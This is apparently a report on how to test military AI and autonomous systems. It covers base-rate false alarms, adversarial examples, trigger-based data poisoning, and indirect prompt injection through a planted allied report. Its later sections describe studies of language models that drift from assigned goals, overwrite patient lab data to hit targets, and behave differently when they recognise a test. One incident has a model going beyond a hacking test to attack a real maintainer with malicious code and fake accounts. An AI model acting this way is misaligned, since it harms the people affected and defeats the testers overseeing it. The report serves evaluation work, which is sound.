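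Real data can also be too old. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes a building in the Iranian city of Minab that the US military had listed as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes there and recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database. The building had become a school, but nobody updated the database. A missile struck it on 28 February 2026, killing more than 170 people, most of them students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US officials told the New York Times that investigators had found the United States responsible.

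These accounts do not show that an AI recogniser chose the school. But any program that drew its targets from that database would have had the same wrong entry, no matter how well it had performed in its own tests.

### Deliberate deception

Unlike bad weather, an enemy deliberately looks for a recogniser's weaknesses. Reim (2020), in *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing*, reported the Pentagon's worry that an enemy could make AI programs detect nonexistent targets or overlook real ones. Decoys can create false targets, while camouflage and smoke can hide real ones. These methods are far older than AI, but a decoy that fools a recogniser need not fool a person. If a network identifies launchers partly by the ground around them, a clearing with a few tyre tracks might be enough to fool it.

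An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which small changes to an image would most alter the network's label for it. Computer scientists call an image altered this way an adversarial example. An enemy can rarely edit the pictures inside a drone's camera, but might paint a calculated pattern on a vehicle's roof.

Adversaries might also try to corrupt the training data, as the Air Force's intelligence chief warned in Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force's Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Suppose an enemy adds pictures of trucks marked with a white triangle and labels them "ambulance". The recogniser might then work normally in every trial and fail only when a triangle appears. Testers who never see the training data would have little chance of finding the fault.

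Ordinary sampling gives no failure rate for attacks like these, because the enemy decides how often they occur. A test team can instead give skilled people time, materials and knowledge of the system, and record how much of each they need to defeat it. As with an automated search, finding no weakness doesn't prove that there is none.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can perform exactly as its tests predicted and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an army searches 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers. The detector flags 95% of the launchers (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of the other vehicles (its specificity).

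Correct alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

Share of alarms that are correct: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

The detector classifies 99% of the vehicles correctly, but launchers are so rare that its mistakes outnumber them. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9% correctly. The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of launchers among the vehicles searched.

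| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

Many trials resemble the bottom row, because testers who have borrowed a few launchers want to see them often. These testers would report that 99% of alarms were correct. In the field, the same detector would send a force after ten harmless vehicles for every launcher. To avoid this mistake, testers should report sensitivity and specificity separately and calculate the share of correct alarms for the mix of vehicles that the force expects.

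For half the alarms to be correct in the original search, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one harmless vehicle in 1,050. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to run it on more than 3,000 independent harmless vehicles with no false alarms. Adding a second sensor with the same sensitivity and specificity as the first would be a far easier way to improve accuracy. If the second sensor checked every alarm and its errors were unrelated to the first sensor's, about 90% of the alarms it confirmed would be correct. Two cameras that both mistake logging trucks for launchers would not provide this improvement, because they share the same error.

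Decoys make the problem worse. If the enemy added 100 decoys that triggered the detector at the same rate as real launchers, they would cause 95 more false alarms, and fewer than 5% of all alarms would be correct.

At ten minutes per alarm, analysts could check the roughly 109 alarms from the original search in about 18 hours. Checking the alarms from a search of a million vehicles with the same proportion of launchers would take them more than 1,800 hours. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the US military used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible earlier. The launcher figures are invented and are not an estimate of Maven's accuracy. But a false-alarm rate that was acceptable at the old pace may be too high at ten times the pace,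 unless more people check the alarms.

### Systems that choose their own inputs

Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system whose inputs testers can't choose, unlike those of the systems discussed so far. It keeps a shared picture of the vessels around a group of warships, using surface radar, surveillance aircraft, submarines' acoustic sensors and reports from allies. It identifies gaps in the picture and chooses which of these sources to query.

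Suppose testers want to know how badly radar jamming affects the picture. Without jamming, the system uses the ships' radar and misses two of 20 vessels. With jamming, it uses a patrol aircraft instead and misses one. The picture was better with jamming, but the source changed along with the test condition, as it did for the drone that used a ground radar in haze. If testers repeat the trial often enough, the comparison is still a fair guide to the effect of jamming when an aircraft is available, but not when the aircraft is elsewhere.

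Testers could find out by withdrawing the aircraft and running the trial again. They could also give the system the same recorded data each time and prevent it from requesting more. That would show how well it combines information, but not how it chooses sources, which they also need to test. They need both kinds of trial and a log of every query and reply.

The system also affects how complete the picture looks, because it addresses only the gaps it has identified. If it treats a stretch of sea as empty, it may send no query there, and nothing will show that a silent vessel in that stretch is missing from the picture. Testers should therefore place some vessels where the system has no reason to look.

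An enemy can also exploit the choice of sources. A system built on a language model may treat an allied report as instructions as well as information. Security researchers have shown that such models can follow commands hidden in text they retrieve, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. A false report might give a plausible position for a fishing boat and include an instruction to ignore all contacts to the north. Software that checks only the format of the position and time would accept the report.

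Testers can plant reports like this and count how often the system obeys them. They must also check the log to see whether the system opened the report, because a run in which it consulted only other sources is no evidence that it would have resisted.

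## Systems that change after they are tested

Suppose the reconnaissance drone passes its trials in March and enters service. In September, a commander asks whether the March results still apply. Richard and colleagues use the term "evidence currency" for whether a past test result still holds for the current system.

Armed forces usually rely on configuration control to decide whether a system's earlier test results still apply. Engineers record the approved version of every part of the system, and nobody may alter a part without approval. As long as the record shows no change, the earlier results are treated as valid. This works well for a machine that changes only when somebody changes it.

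### Four kinds of change

A declared software update is the easiest change to handle. Engineers record the new version, and testers decide which tests to repeat. But the record has to include everything that affects behaviour. Richard and colleagues point out that new standing instructions or a new tool can make an AI agent behave differently even if the underlying model's version stays the same. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers might also alter it without telling anyone. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a presidential memorandum directs US departments to ensure that AI systems troops depend on cannot be modified without prior approval.

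The environment can also change while the system stays the same. The Department of Defense gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by satellite. It was built for a minor conflict, but commanders later need it in a major war where satellite signals are unavailable. Its old test results are still correct for the original conditions, but the aircraft no longer operates in them.

The other two kinds of change happen inside the system without anyone ordering them. Stored memory changes behaviour when a system keeps notes and consults them later. Online learning changes the model itself, for example by adjusting a neural network's weights during use.

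| Change | Example | Does configuration control detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared software update | Engineers install a new route planner | Yes |
| Changed environment | The enemy starts jamming satellite navigation | No |
| Stored memory | The drone notes that one valley is usually empty and stops searching it | Only if the record covers the contents of memory |
| Online learning | The recogniser adjusts its weights after each flight | Only if engineers compare the weights with the approved copy |

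Engineers could easily compare the drone's memory and weights with approved copies, but a system designed to remember or learn would fail that check after almost every flight. The check would also show only that the files differ, not whether the drone now performs better or worse.

### When an inference is passed on as a fact

Richard and colleagues illustrate the memory problem with a hypothetical system that keeps a shared picture of the vessels around a group of warships. The system carries this picture over from one officer's watch to the next without distinguishing its own inferences from what the sensors reported.

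Suppose the radar picks up a slow vessel at two in the morning, and the system infers that it is a fishing boat. When another officer takes over at four, the display shows "fishing boat", exactly as it does for a vessel that an aircraft has photographed. The officer can't tell that one of the labels is a guess. The system also treats the guess as confirmed, so it doesn't query the aircraft.

Nobody has installed new software, so the version number is the same and nothing prompts a retest. The configuration record shows no change, although the system now behaves in a way its testers never saw. This scenario is invented, but it could happen with any system that stores its conclusions and reads them later.

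If every trial starts with an empty memory, the results represent only the system's first watch. Testers can measure the effect of memory by keeping the software, task and surroundings the same and varying only the stored notes. They might give one copy of the system an empty memory and another the notes from three weeks at sea. If the second copy consistently sends fewer queries to the aircraft, the notes caused the difference. Richard and colleagues cite a study that used a similar memory-free comparison to show that accumulated memory had changed an agent's behaviour. Testers can also plant false notes and see how far those notes influence later plans.

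The officer would be better informed if the system labelled each entry with its source, its time, and whether it is an observation or an inference. The system must add these labels when it creates the entry, but Richard and colleagues report that few systems do.

But labels would not correct the mistakes. If an aircraft later identifies the fishing boat as a missile boat, the correction has to reach every summary, copy and plan that relied on the first entry. According to Richard and colleagues, current designs often do this poorly once information has spread between agents and sessions. Old and new entries can both remain, with no indication of which is right. Testers could plant an error, correct it, and measure how long the last copy takes to change, because a correction that takes an hour may be useless if the missile boat is twenty minutes away.

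### Learning in use

The 2025 guidebook calls online learning "dynamic learning" and says it is not yet widespread. Its discussion of online learning names no real system and uses a hypothetical vehicle as its example, so the difficulties it lists are mainly predictions about military systems rather than findings from systems in service.

In the guidebook's example, an autonomous vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable. Testers would have to judge whether it was sensible and how it affects the vehicle on other brown surfaces, such as a dirt road it needs to use.

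*The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)* (Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs, 2019) points out that an adaptive system may learn from the test itself, and so give a different result each time. If a learning drone misses a truck on Monday and finds it on the same course on Tuesday, the repeated trial doesn't show whether the drone has become better at searching or has only learned the course.

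Testers can restore the drone's software to the same saved version before each trial. This makes the trials comparable, but the results apply only to that version. To test the learning process, they would have to give many copies different experience, such as a month over desert or a month over forest, and then put them all through the same trials. If a hundred drones learn separately in service, they will soon become slightly different systems, and a test of one will be weaker evidence about the others.

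Learning can also make a system worse. The Department warns of gradual drift away from the required performance, and of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. The danger is greatest for rare but important situations. A drone that spent six months over desert might lose its ability to recognise trucks in snow, and its recent results would not show the loss.

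A military reason to accept these problems is that an enemy can exploit the predictable behavior of a machine that never adapts, while a machine that learns could keep up with new tactics. The Department therefore counts it as a risk to forgo dynamic learning where it would have helped, as well as to field a version that doesn't work properly.

### Preventing or limiting change

The simplest remedy is to freeze the model so that it keeps the weights that testers examined. The drone then can't learn from its mistakes or from a new enemy tactic. Its behavior can also still change if its environment changes or if the notes stored outside the model change.

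Clearing the memory removes the notes. This is easy between trials, but in service it can remove the reason for having the system. An officer who took over a blank picture would have to rebuild it while on watch. A compromise would be to keep the observations and delete the inferences, if the system had labelled which were which.

Richard and colleagues also describe designs that freeze the parts that control action and let only other parts, such as memory, adapt. This makes the cause of a change easier to find, although the frozen parts can still act differently when the memory they read has changed.

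Developers can also allow learning only between missions. The drone records data in flight, engineers use the data to retrain a copy on the ground, and testers check the copy before anyone installs it. Each change is then a declared update, which configuration control can handle. This delays improvements, because each release needs testing, and the drone repeats its mistakes in the meantime. Project Maven planned to refine its algorithms this way during the first days at a new location. Learning between missions is probably the best compromise for many weapons, provided that testers can keep up with the updates.

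Testers can also approve a limited range of changes in advance. They might test the drone with its recognition threshold at 0.75, at 0.85 and at several points between, then let it move the threshold within that range. This limit would have prevented the rise to 0.9 in the earlier example. Approving a range works for a few settings that people can understand, but it is much harder to do for hundreds of millions of weights, because a small change in many of them can have a large effect on behaviour. Narrow limits also leave the system less room to adapt.

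### Regression testing when results vary

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. With conventional software, engineers can give both versions the same input and investigate any difference in the output. This doesn't work for a planner that can give two different plans for the same problem, since even an unchanged version would often seem to have failed. Testers have to run each version many times and compare how often each result occurs.

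Suppose engineers install a new route planner in the drone. Testers run 200 independent simulated flights with the old planner and 200 with the new one, in the same mix of conditions.

| Result | Old planner | New planner |
|---|---|---|
| Found the truck | 180 (90%) | 168 (84%) |
| Searched from the ridge | 140 (70%) | 90 (45%) |
| Searched from the valley | 60 (30%) | 110 (55%) |

The success rate fell by six percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about one, so the new planner could be much worse or no worse. If 1,000 flights with each version had given the same percentages, the interval would run from a fall of about nine points to a fall of about three, and testers could be confident that performance had declined.

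The change in the choice of route is much clearer. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Here it is about 0.047. Two batches of 200 flights with the same planner would give a value above 0.007 only about one time in twenty. The new planner almost certainly chooses routes differently, and testers should find out why before they accept it, even though the success rates are inconclusive.

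A test that finds no clear difference between two versions does not prove that they are equally good, because the test may have been too small. Testers should decide beforehand how large a drop in performance they would accept, and then show that the real drop is smaller. Suppose the old and new planners both have a true success rate of 90% of flights. Testers would need about 1,240 flights with each version to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new one is less than three percentage points worse.

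Developers can reduce this work by isolating safety-critical software, such as flight control, from the rest. A change to the drone's map display would then need only a limited test. The Department of Defense recommends this but acknowledges that it costs more at the start and needs a modular design. Isolation would help less where several functions depend on one large network or share one memory.

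### Monitoring, retesting and expiry dates

Drift monitoring makes the same kind of comparison for a system in service. A monitor might compare the routes the drone chose each week with those it chose in the trials. Richard and colleagues say that most existing monitors track the input data, for example by checking whether the pictures have become darker, and that methods for monitoring an agent's behaviour are less mature. The inputs can look normal even when the contents of memory change what the system does.

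Monitoring takes staff time and communications capacity, and some of its alarms are false. If a daily check wrongly raises an alarm 5% of the time, each drone will produce about 18 false alarms a year. Even a correct alarm doesn't show why the drone's behavior changed. The drone may have started choosing the valley more often because its memory has changed, or because the enemy has moved guns to the ridge.

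Richard and colleagues suggest separating these causes by keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the system exactly as testers approved it, and regularly giving it a sample of the inputs from real missions. If the twin also chooses the valley, the new surroundings probably explain the choice. If it chooses the ridge, the cause is more likely the fielded drone's memory or learning. The comparison works best for one decision at a time, because once the twin has chosen a different route, the recorded pictures no longer show what it would have seen.

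Scheduled retesting can find problems that a monitor misses, because testers can recreate rare situations that the drone hasn't met for months. Between tests, though, the force still relies on old results. Retesting also takes people, test ranges and computing time away from other work, and may interrupt operations. The Department of Defense notes that contracts may not provide for continuous testing and that current policy does not always support it.

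An expiry date makes that reliance explicit. Testers might declare their results valid for 90 days or 500 flying hours, or until the drone moves to another region. Richard and colleagues want evidence to carry such conditions, and want a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. They also suggest requiring a system to be approved again when its behaviour has moved too far from the approved baseline, an approach modelled on aviation and nuclear power.

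A fixed expiry date for test evidence is simple to enforce but somewhat arbitrary, because a learning system might change on its second day and one that no longer learns might behave the same for years on familiar terrain. Testers could base the date on how quickly behaviour changed during long trials, although the first months of a war may differ greatly from those trials. If the evidence expired in the middle of a campaign, the commander would have to ground the drones or waive the rule. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they borrow from other fields remain untested in military command and control.

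### US rules on retesting

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testers to verify, validate and test any changes to a weapon after its first operational tests, to ensure that the changes have not degraded critical safety features. Testers must use automated tools such as simulation where feasible, and identify any new operating states.

Each new or revised state, such as "searching" or "following", must be tested further if the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation orders it. A change to the state transition matrix, the rules for moving between states, may require a new operational test of the whole system. The service that owns the weapon must also arrange monitoring to identify when changes to the design or the environment require more testing. Senior officials must review the weapon again if it differs enough from the approved version.

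These rules suit a machine whose states engineers can list, but they are harder to apply to online learning. A drone that learns may keep the same two states but need less and less evidence before it switches from searching to following. If each small adjustment counts as a change to the transitions, the drone could need a new operational test after every flight. If no adjustment counts, they could add up to a large change without a retest. Testers could avoid both outcomes by setting a limit on the total change in behaviour and retesting when the drone reaches it.

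Testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This rule fits learning between missions better, because engineers can make such a change quickly and still declare it. The guidebook also summarises an international declaration on military AI, under which states should use processes such as monitoring to check that self-learning systems have not lost critical safety features.

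The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't cover the reconnaissance drone or the system that maintains the warships' picture, even though a mistake by either could lead someone else to fire. The Department advises test teams to apply the directive's principles to all autonomous systems as good practice, but the directive doesn't require this for these systems.

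The rules may also change soon. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year so that it keeps pace with AI. Later that month, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary with concerns about a rapid update and asked how the Department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing.

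## Systems that revise their goals or recognise a test

Testers need a fixed objective to grade a flight, and they lose it if the reconnaissance drone changes its own goal and abandons the truck to watch a bridge. Subgoals also make the objective harder to identify, because the drone can leave the truck while still following its order. Suppose the commander wants to know where the truck is taking its cargo, and the road ahead crosses a river. The drone could sensibly save fuel by waiting at the bridge. But if the truck turns off to a farm and the drone keeps watching the bridge, watching the bridge has replaced the original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this intrinsification, meaning that a system adopts a means to its goal as a permanent objective. A tester who watched only the first half of the flight could not tell whether the drone was treating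 the bridge as a means or as the goal itself.

### Initiative or disobedience

Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as a campaign develops. It may do this in response to new intelligence, as its designers intended, or because it has misread the commander's intent. The new priorities can be identical in both cases. Lower levels receive new tasks based on these priorities, so a misreading at the top spreads downwards.

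The drone's flight to the bridge can have the same two causes. Suppose its order tells it to follow the grey pickup and mentions that the pickup may use the bridge. Just before the radio fails, the drone receives a report that the pickup will cross the bridge at noon. The drone might go to the bridge because of the report. Or its software might have treated the order's remark about the bridge as an instruction to watch it, in which case the drone would have gone there without the report. The position log and the camera pictures would look the same in both cases.

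A record of the software's reasoning might show that it opened the report shortly before the drone changed course. This helps, but Richard and colleagues point out that such records show what a system consulted before its behaviour changed, not which item caused the change. Even if the software opened the report, the drone may still have gone to the bridge because of the misreading.

Testers can get stronger evidence by replaying the flight in simulation and changing one thing at a time, because the two explanations then predict different results.

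| Version of the flight | If the report caused the change | If a misread order caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Original order, with the report | Goes to the bridge | Goes to the bridge |
| Original order, no report | Stays with the truck | Goes to the bridge |
| Order without the remark about the bridge, with the report | Goes to the bridge | Stays with the truck |
| Order without the remark, no report | Stays with the truck | Stays with the truck |

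Testers would have to fly each version many times, because a planner's choices can vary between runs. If the drone left the truck on 18 of 20 flights with the report and on 17 of 20 without it, the report was probably not the main cause. However, testers can vary only the causes they have thought of, and both causes may act together. A replay also reproduces only the recorded set-up, not everything about the system in service.

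If the drone's software uses language, testers can also ask it what its task is and why it changed course. If it says its task is to watch the bridge, it has lost the order. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because language models have often described a goal or rule correctly and then acted against it.

A change may still be unacceptable when its cause is known. Even if the report justified going to the bridge, the commander may have wanted to make that decision. Richard and colleagues distinguish command, which sets the intent, from control, which adjusts the plan as the situation changes. A system that reorders priorities takes over part of control, often when no one has decided that it should.

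Commanders could state in the order which priorities the drone may change. For example, it might be free to choose where to watch the truck from, but need permission to lose sight of it deliberately for more than ten minutes. Testers could then check most flights against the camera record. The disadvantage is that the drone would stay with the truck even when an experienced officer would have gone ahead to the bridge.

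### Measuring goal drift

Richard and colleagues found no accepted criterion for goal drift in current military testing. Researchers have proposed several measures, but these are at an early stage and nobody has standardised them. The most detailed experiments use language models in civilian simulations.

Arike and colleagues put four language models in charge of an invented investment fund. The instructions gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but never directly ordered it to switch. Each stock served one goal or the other, so the researchers could measure drift from the models' purchases and did not have to trust what the models wrote about their motives:

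drift = share of money invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

If a model invested 80% of its money in line with the goal when it was not under pressure, and 60% when it was, it would score 0.2. The maximum score is 1, and a model that did better under pressure scored 0.

When the models were simply told their goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was profit. Explicitly instructing them to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

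That instruction was less effective when the models had to switch goals by themselves. In another experiment, they had to pursue profit temporarily, notice when the fund had reached a set condition, and then return to reducing emissions. Three of the four drifted substantially, and they drifted more after longer periods of pursuing profit. They were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones. The fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs. A drone would fail similarly if it climbed to restore its radio link and then never resumed its search.

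Newer models resist this kind of pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with more recent models. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 rounds, while the older GPT-4o mini did. But when the newer models took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant across the trading experiments. Each experiment had just ten runs, and a smaller one in a simulated emergency room suggested the effect depends heavily on the setting.

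Inherited drift would matter for a military planner that takes over a half-finished operation from another system. A test team would miss it if every trial started with a clean record, so some should start with the record of a mission already going wrong.

Menon and colleagues also found that a model can appear to drift because its instructions are unclear. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, struggled to follow its goal perfectly under the original instructions, but did so consistently once told that it had to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. Testers who see what looks like drift should therefore try rewording the order before concluding that the system has abandoned it.

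### Broken rules and changed orders

A system can also keep its goal but break the rules on how to reach it. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 language models on 40 simulated workplace tasks, nearly half of them medical. Each task combined a performance target with ethical, legal or safety rules, and gave the model files it could alter. In one task, the model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model described the laboratory results of 25 other patients as probable data-entry errors and overwrote them with qualifying values.

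The models attempted each task in two versions. One version included an order to reach the target, while the other only made clear how much depended on reaching it. A panel of AI judges found deliberate violations in 0% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model, and nine of the 12 models committed them in at least a quarter of their runs. The model with no violations, Claude Opus 4.7, could still have a violation rate of up to 8.8% on such tasks, at 95% confidence, because the test included only 40 tasks.

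Small differences in the assigned role had large effects. Models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when the task was to prepare a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was to prepare a grant renewal, although the possible actions were almost the same. A drone that stays out of forbidden zones while following a truck might therefore need a separate test of whether it does so while searching for a missing pilot.

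The newer model broke the rules less often than its predecessor in five of nine product families and more often in the other four, although only two of the increases were clearly more than chance. A test team that accepts an upgraded model should therefore repeat its tests of rule-breaking as well as its tests of skill.

Li and colleagues later had each model judge its own runs. The 11 models that had broken rules identified 61% to 96% of their violations as unethical. Asking these models about ethics would have made them look much safer than they were. The tasks were artificial and no people checked the judges' verdicts, so the percentages are not estimates of misconduct in ordinary use.

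A system is at fault if it keeps pursuing its original goal after a commander changes the order. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models respond to changes of goal in 315 simulated banking, airline and retail tasks. A simulated customer might ask about recent transactions and then decide to dispute one. In a set of new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of these changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%.

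"Recovered" meant only that the model acknowledged the new goal and did not pass the customer to a person. On a broader measure of how well the models carried out the same airline tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.9% and GPT-4o only 59.5%. A drone that acknowledged an order to watch the bridge but kept following the truck would have counted as recovered. Military testers would need to measure when the drone acknowledges a new order, when it first acts on it, and when it completes it.

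None of these experiments used a fielded weapon, and several of the models are now old, so the figures cannot predict how often a military system would drift or break rules. Test teams could still borrow the designs. They could give a drone two aims that require different flights, add messages that favour the wrong one, and measure how much flying time it spends on each.

### When a system recognises a test

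All of these measurements rely on a system behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. That is a safe assumption for a truck's brakes, but not for a language model that can detect signs of a test in its instructions or surroundings. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers it much harder to establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity than to measure what it can do.

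A system that recognises a test might follow its rules more carefully, making it look safer than it is. It might also break them because it treats the people and equipment around it as simulated.

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

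UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute discovered the problem because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet, and that the researchers were not yet sure how far the agent had treated the situation as fictional.

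The model had called its targets "personas", which suggested it attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run in a simulation where the model could not harm anyone. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

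When the researchers asked the model separately after about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

These results make it unlikely that the model attacked only because it had mistaken a person for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have used motivated reasoning to justify continuing. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such files too. The experiment works like the altered drone flights. The researchers changed the supposed reason for the action and found that the action stayed the same.

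Other models had similar problems. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, and six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models.

The newest model in the comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, did much better. The researchers concluded from its records that this may be partly because it more often wrote that someone might be testing its conduct. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation so often that they could not be confident in the results.

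### What recognition does to the evidence

Suppose a planning system completes 3,000 independent simulated missions without breaking a rule. If it behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, testers can be 95% confident that it breaks rules on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such missions. But if it described 2,700 of the missions as tests, and testers suspect that it is more careful when it does so, only the other 300 are good evidence of how it would behave on missions it treats as real. Those 300 show only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. Even that limit may be too low, because the system could respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

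Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the system recognised the test and might have acted differently in real use. This is partly because some models also describe real use as a simulation.

Systems can also receive false information about whether they are in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no other cases as serious.

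These cases are therefore rare, but armed forces mix the real and the simulated in other ways. For example, after a real drone flies a trial against simulated enemy guns, its software might keep a note that guns in that valley are simulated, and the drone might later ignore a real one. Testers can check for this by planting such a note and then sending the drone on a simulated mission in which it is supposed to treat the guns as real.

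### How far this applies to military systems

A system that writes "this is a test" may still act the same way. Mythos 5 provides some support for this, because its answers about the maintainer changed with the evidence while its actions did not. Newer models may also attack less because developers have trained them better, and mention tests more often for an unrelated reason.

Järviniemi and colleagues observed that models which wrote that someone might be testing them generally did not go on to attack. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not prove that recognising a possible test caused them to hold back. To find out, testers would have to vary the signs of a test while keeping the task the same, and see whether the system's conduct changed.

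The sceptic's stronger argument is that most military autonomous systems have no model of being tested. A missile's seeker, the drone's truck recogniser and a route planner with hand-written rules cannot represent an evaluator or reason about what one wants to see. Such software could still behave differently on a test range, for instance if the recogniser had learned to rely on the range's gravel tracks. But this is an ordinary problem with training data, and testers can look for it by moving the trial elsewhere.

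The problem becomes more serious when designers use a language model to interpret orders or make plans. Armed forces are moving towards similar software agents. Richard and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. If such a system contains a language model, testers should record every remark it makes about being tested, and report results with and without the runs in which it makes one. They should also compare its behaviour in trials and in service, where there should be fewer signs of a test.

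## Groups of machines and their human supervisors

Suppose the army is satisfied with the reconnaissance drone and buys twenty. The drones divide the valley among themselves and share sightings by radio, and one officer supervises them all. The tests covered a single drone, but the army will depend on the group and on the officer's ability to step in when something goes wrong.

### Why tests of single machines do not add up

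Suppose each drone is always in one of five modes: searching, following, relaying messages, returning or waiting. Testers can try a single drone in every mode with five flights. Twenty drones have 5²⁰ possible combinations of modes, or about 95 trillion. A computer that simulated one combination a minute would need about 181 million years to try them all.

If the drones are interchangeable and only the number in each mode matters, there are 10,626 combinations, and the computer could finish in a little over a week. But drones in a real group are rarely interchangeable. A drone that returns to base from the edge of the valley leaves a small gap in the search, but if it was relaying messages for six others, all six also lose contact with the officer.

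Testers could skip most combinations if they could predict what the group will do from what each drone does alone. Emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of a whole that nobody can trace to any one component, often prevents this. Suppose each drone gives way whenever it meets another aircraft in a narrow pass. The rule works in every trial of a single drone, but when two drones meet in the pass, each waits for the other until both run low on fuel, although neither has a fault.

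Emergent behaviour can also be useful. If one drone crashes, the others nearby may spread out to cover its search area, even though nobody programmed them to. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to show both that useful emergent behaviour is reliable and that harmful behaviour is unlikely.

Testing a small group may not show how a large one behaves. Suppose that when one drone reports a truck, every other drone checks the report against its own pictures. Each has a 6% chance of confirming a false report and sending that confirmation to the rest.

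Further false reports in a group of five: 4 × 0.06 = 0.24

Further false reports in a group of twenty: 19 × 0.06 = 1.14

In the group of five, each false report causes an average of about 0.25 more, so the error soon dies out. In the group of twenty, each causes more than one, and false reports can multiply until much of the group is chasing a truck that isn't there. The calculation is rough because it ignores that a drone that has already been fooled can't be fooled again. Even so, a successful trial with five drones is weak evidence that a group of twenty will perform well.

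Armed forces have flown much larger groups. In October 2016, three American fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and the Pentagon reported that the drones had made collective decisions and flown in formation. The flight showed that such a group could work, but it counts as one trial of reliability rather than 103, because the drones shared the same software, weather and messages.

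### Plans that conflict only when combined

Engineers who connect conventional components agree beforehand on what will pass between them. They might specify that one component sends altitude in metres, as a number between 0 and 12,000. Testers can then try each component with the inputs it will receive. AI agents that exchange ordinary language have no such specification, because one agent writes the message during the mission and another interprets it. According to Richard and colleagues, tests of separate agents therefore poorly predict how the assembled system will behave.

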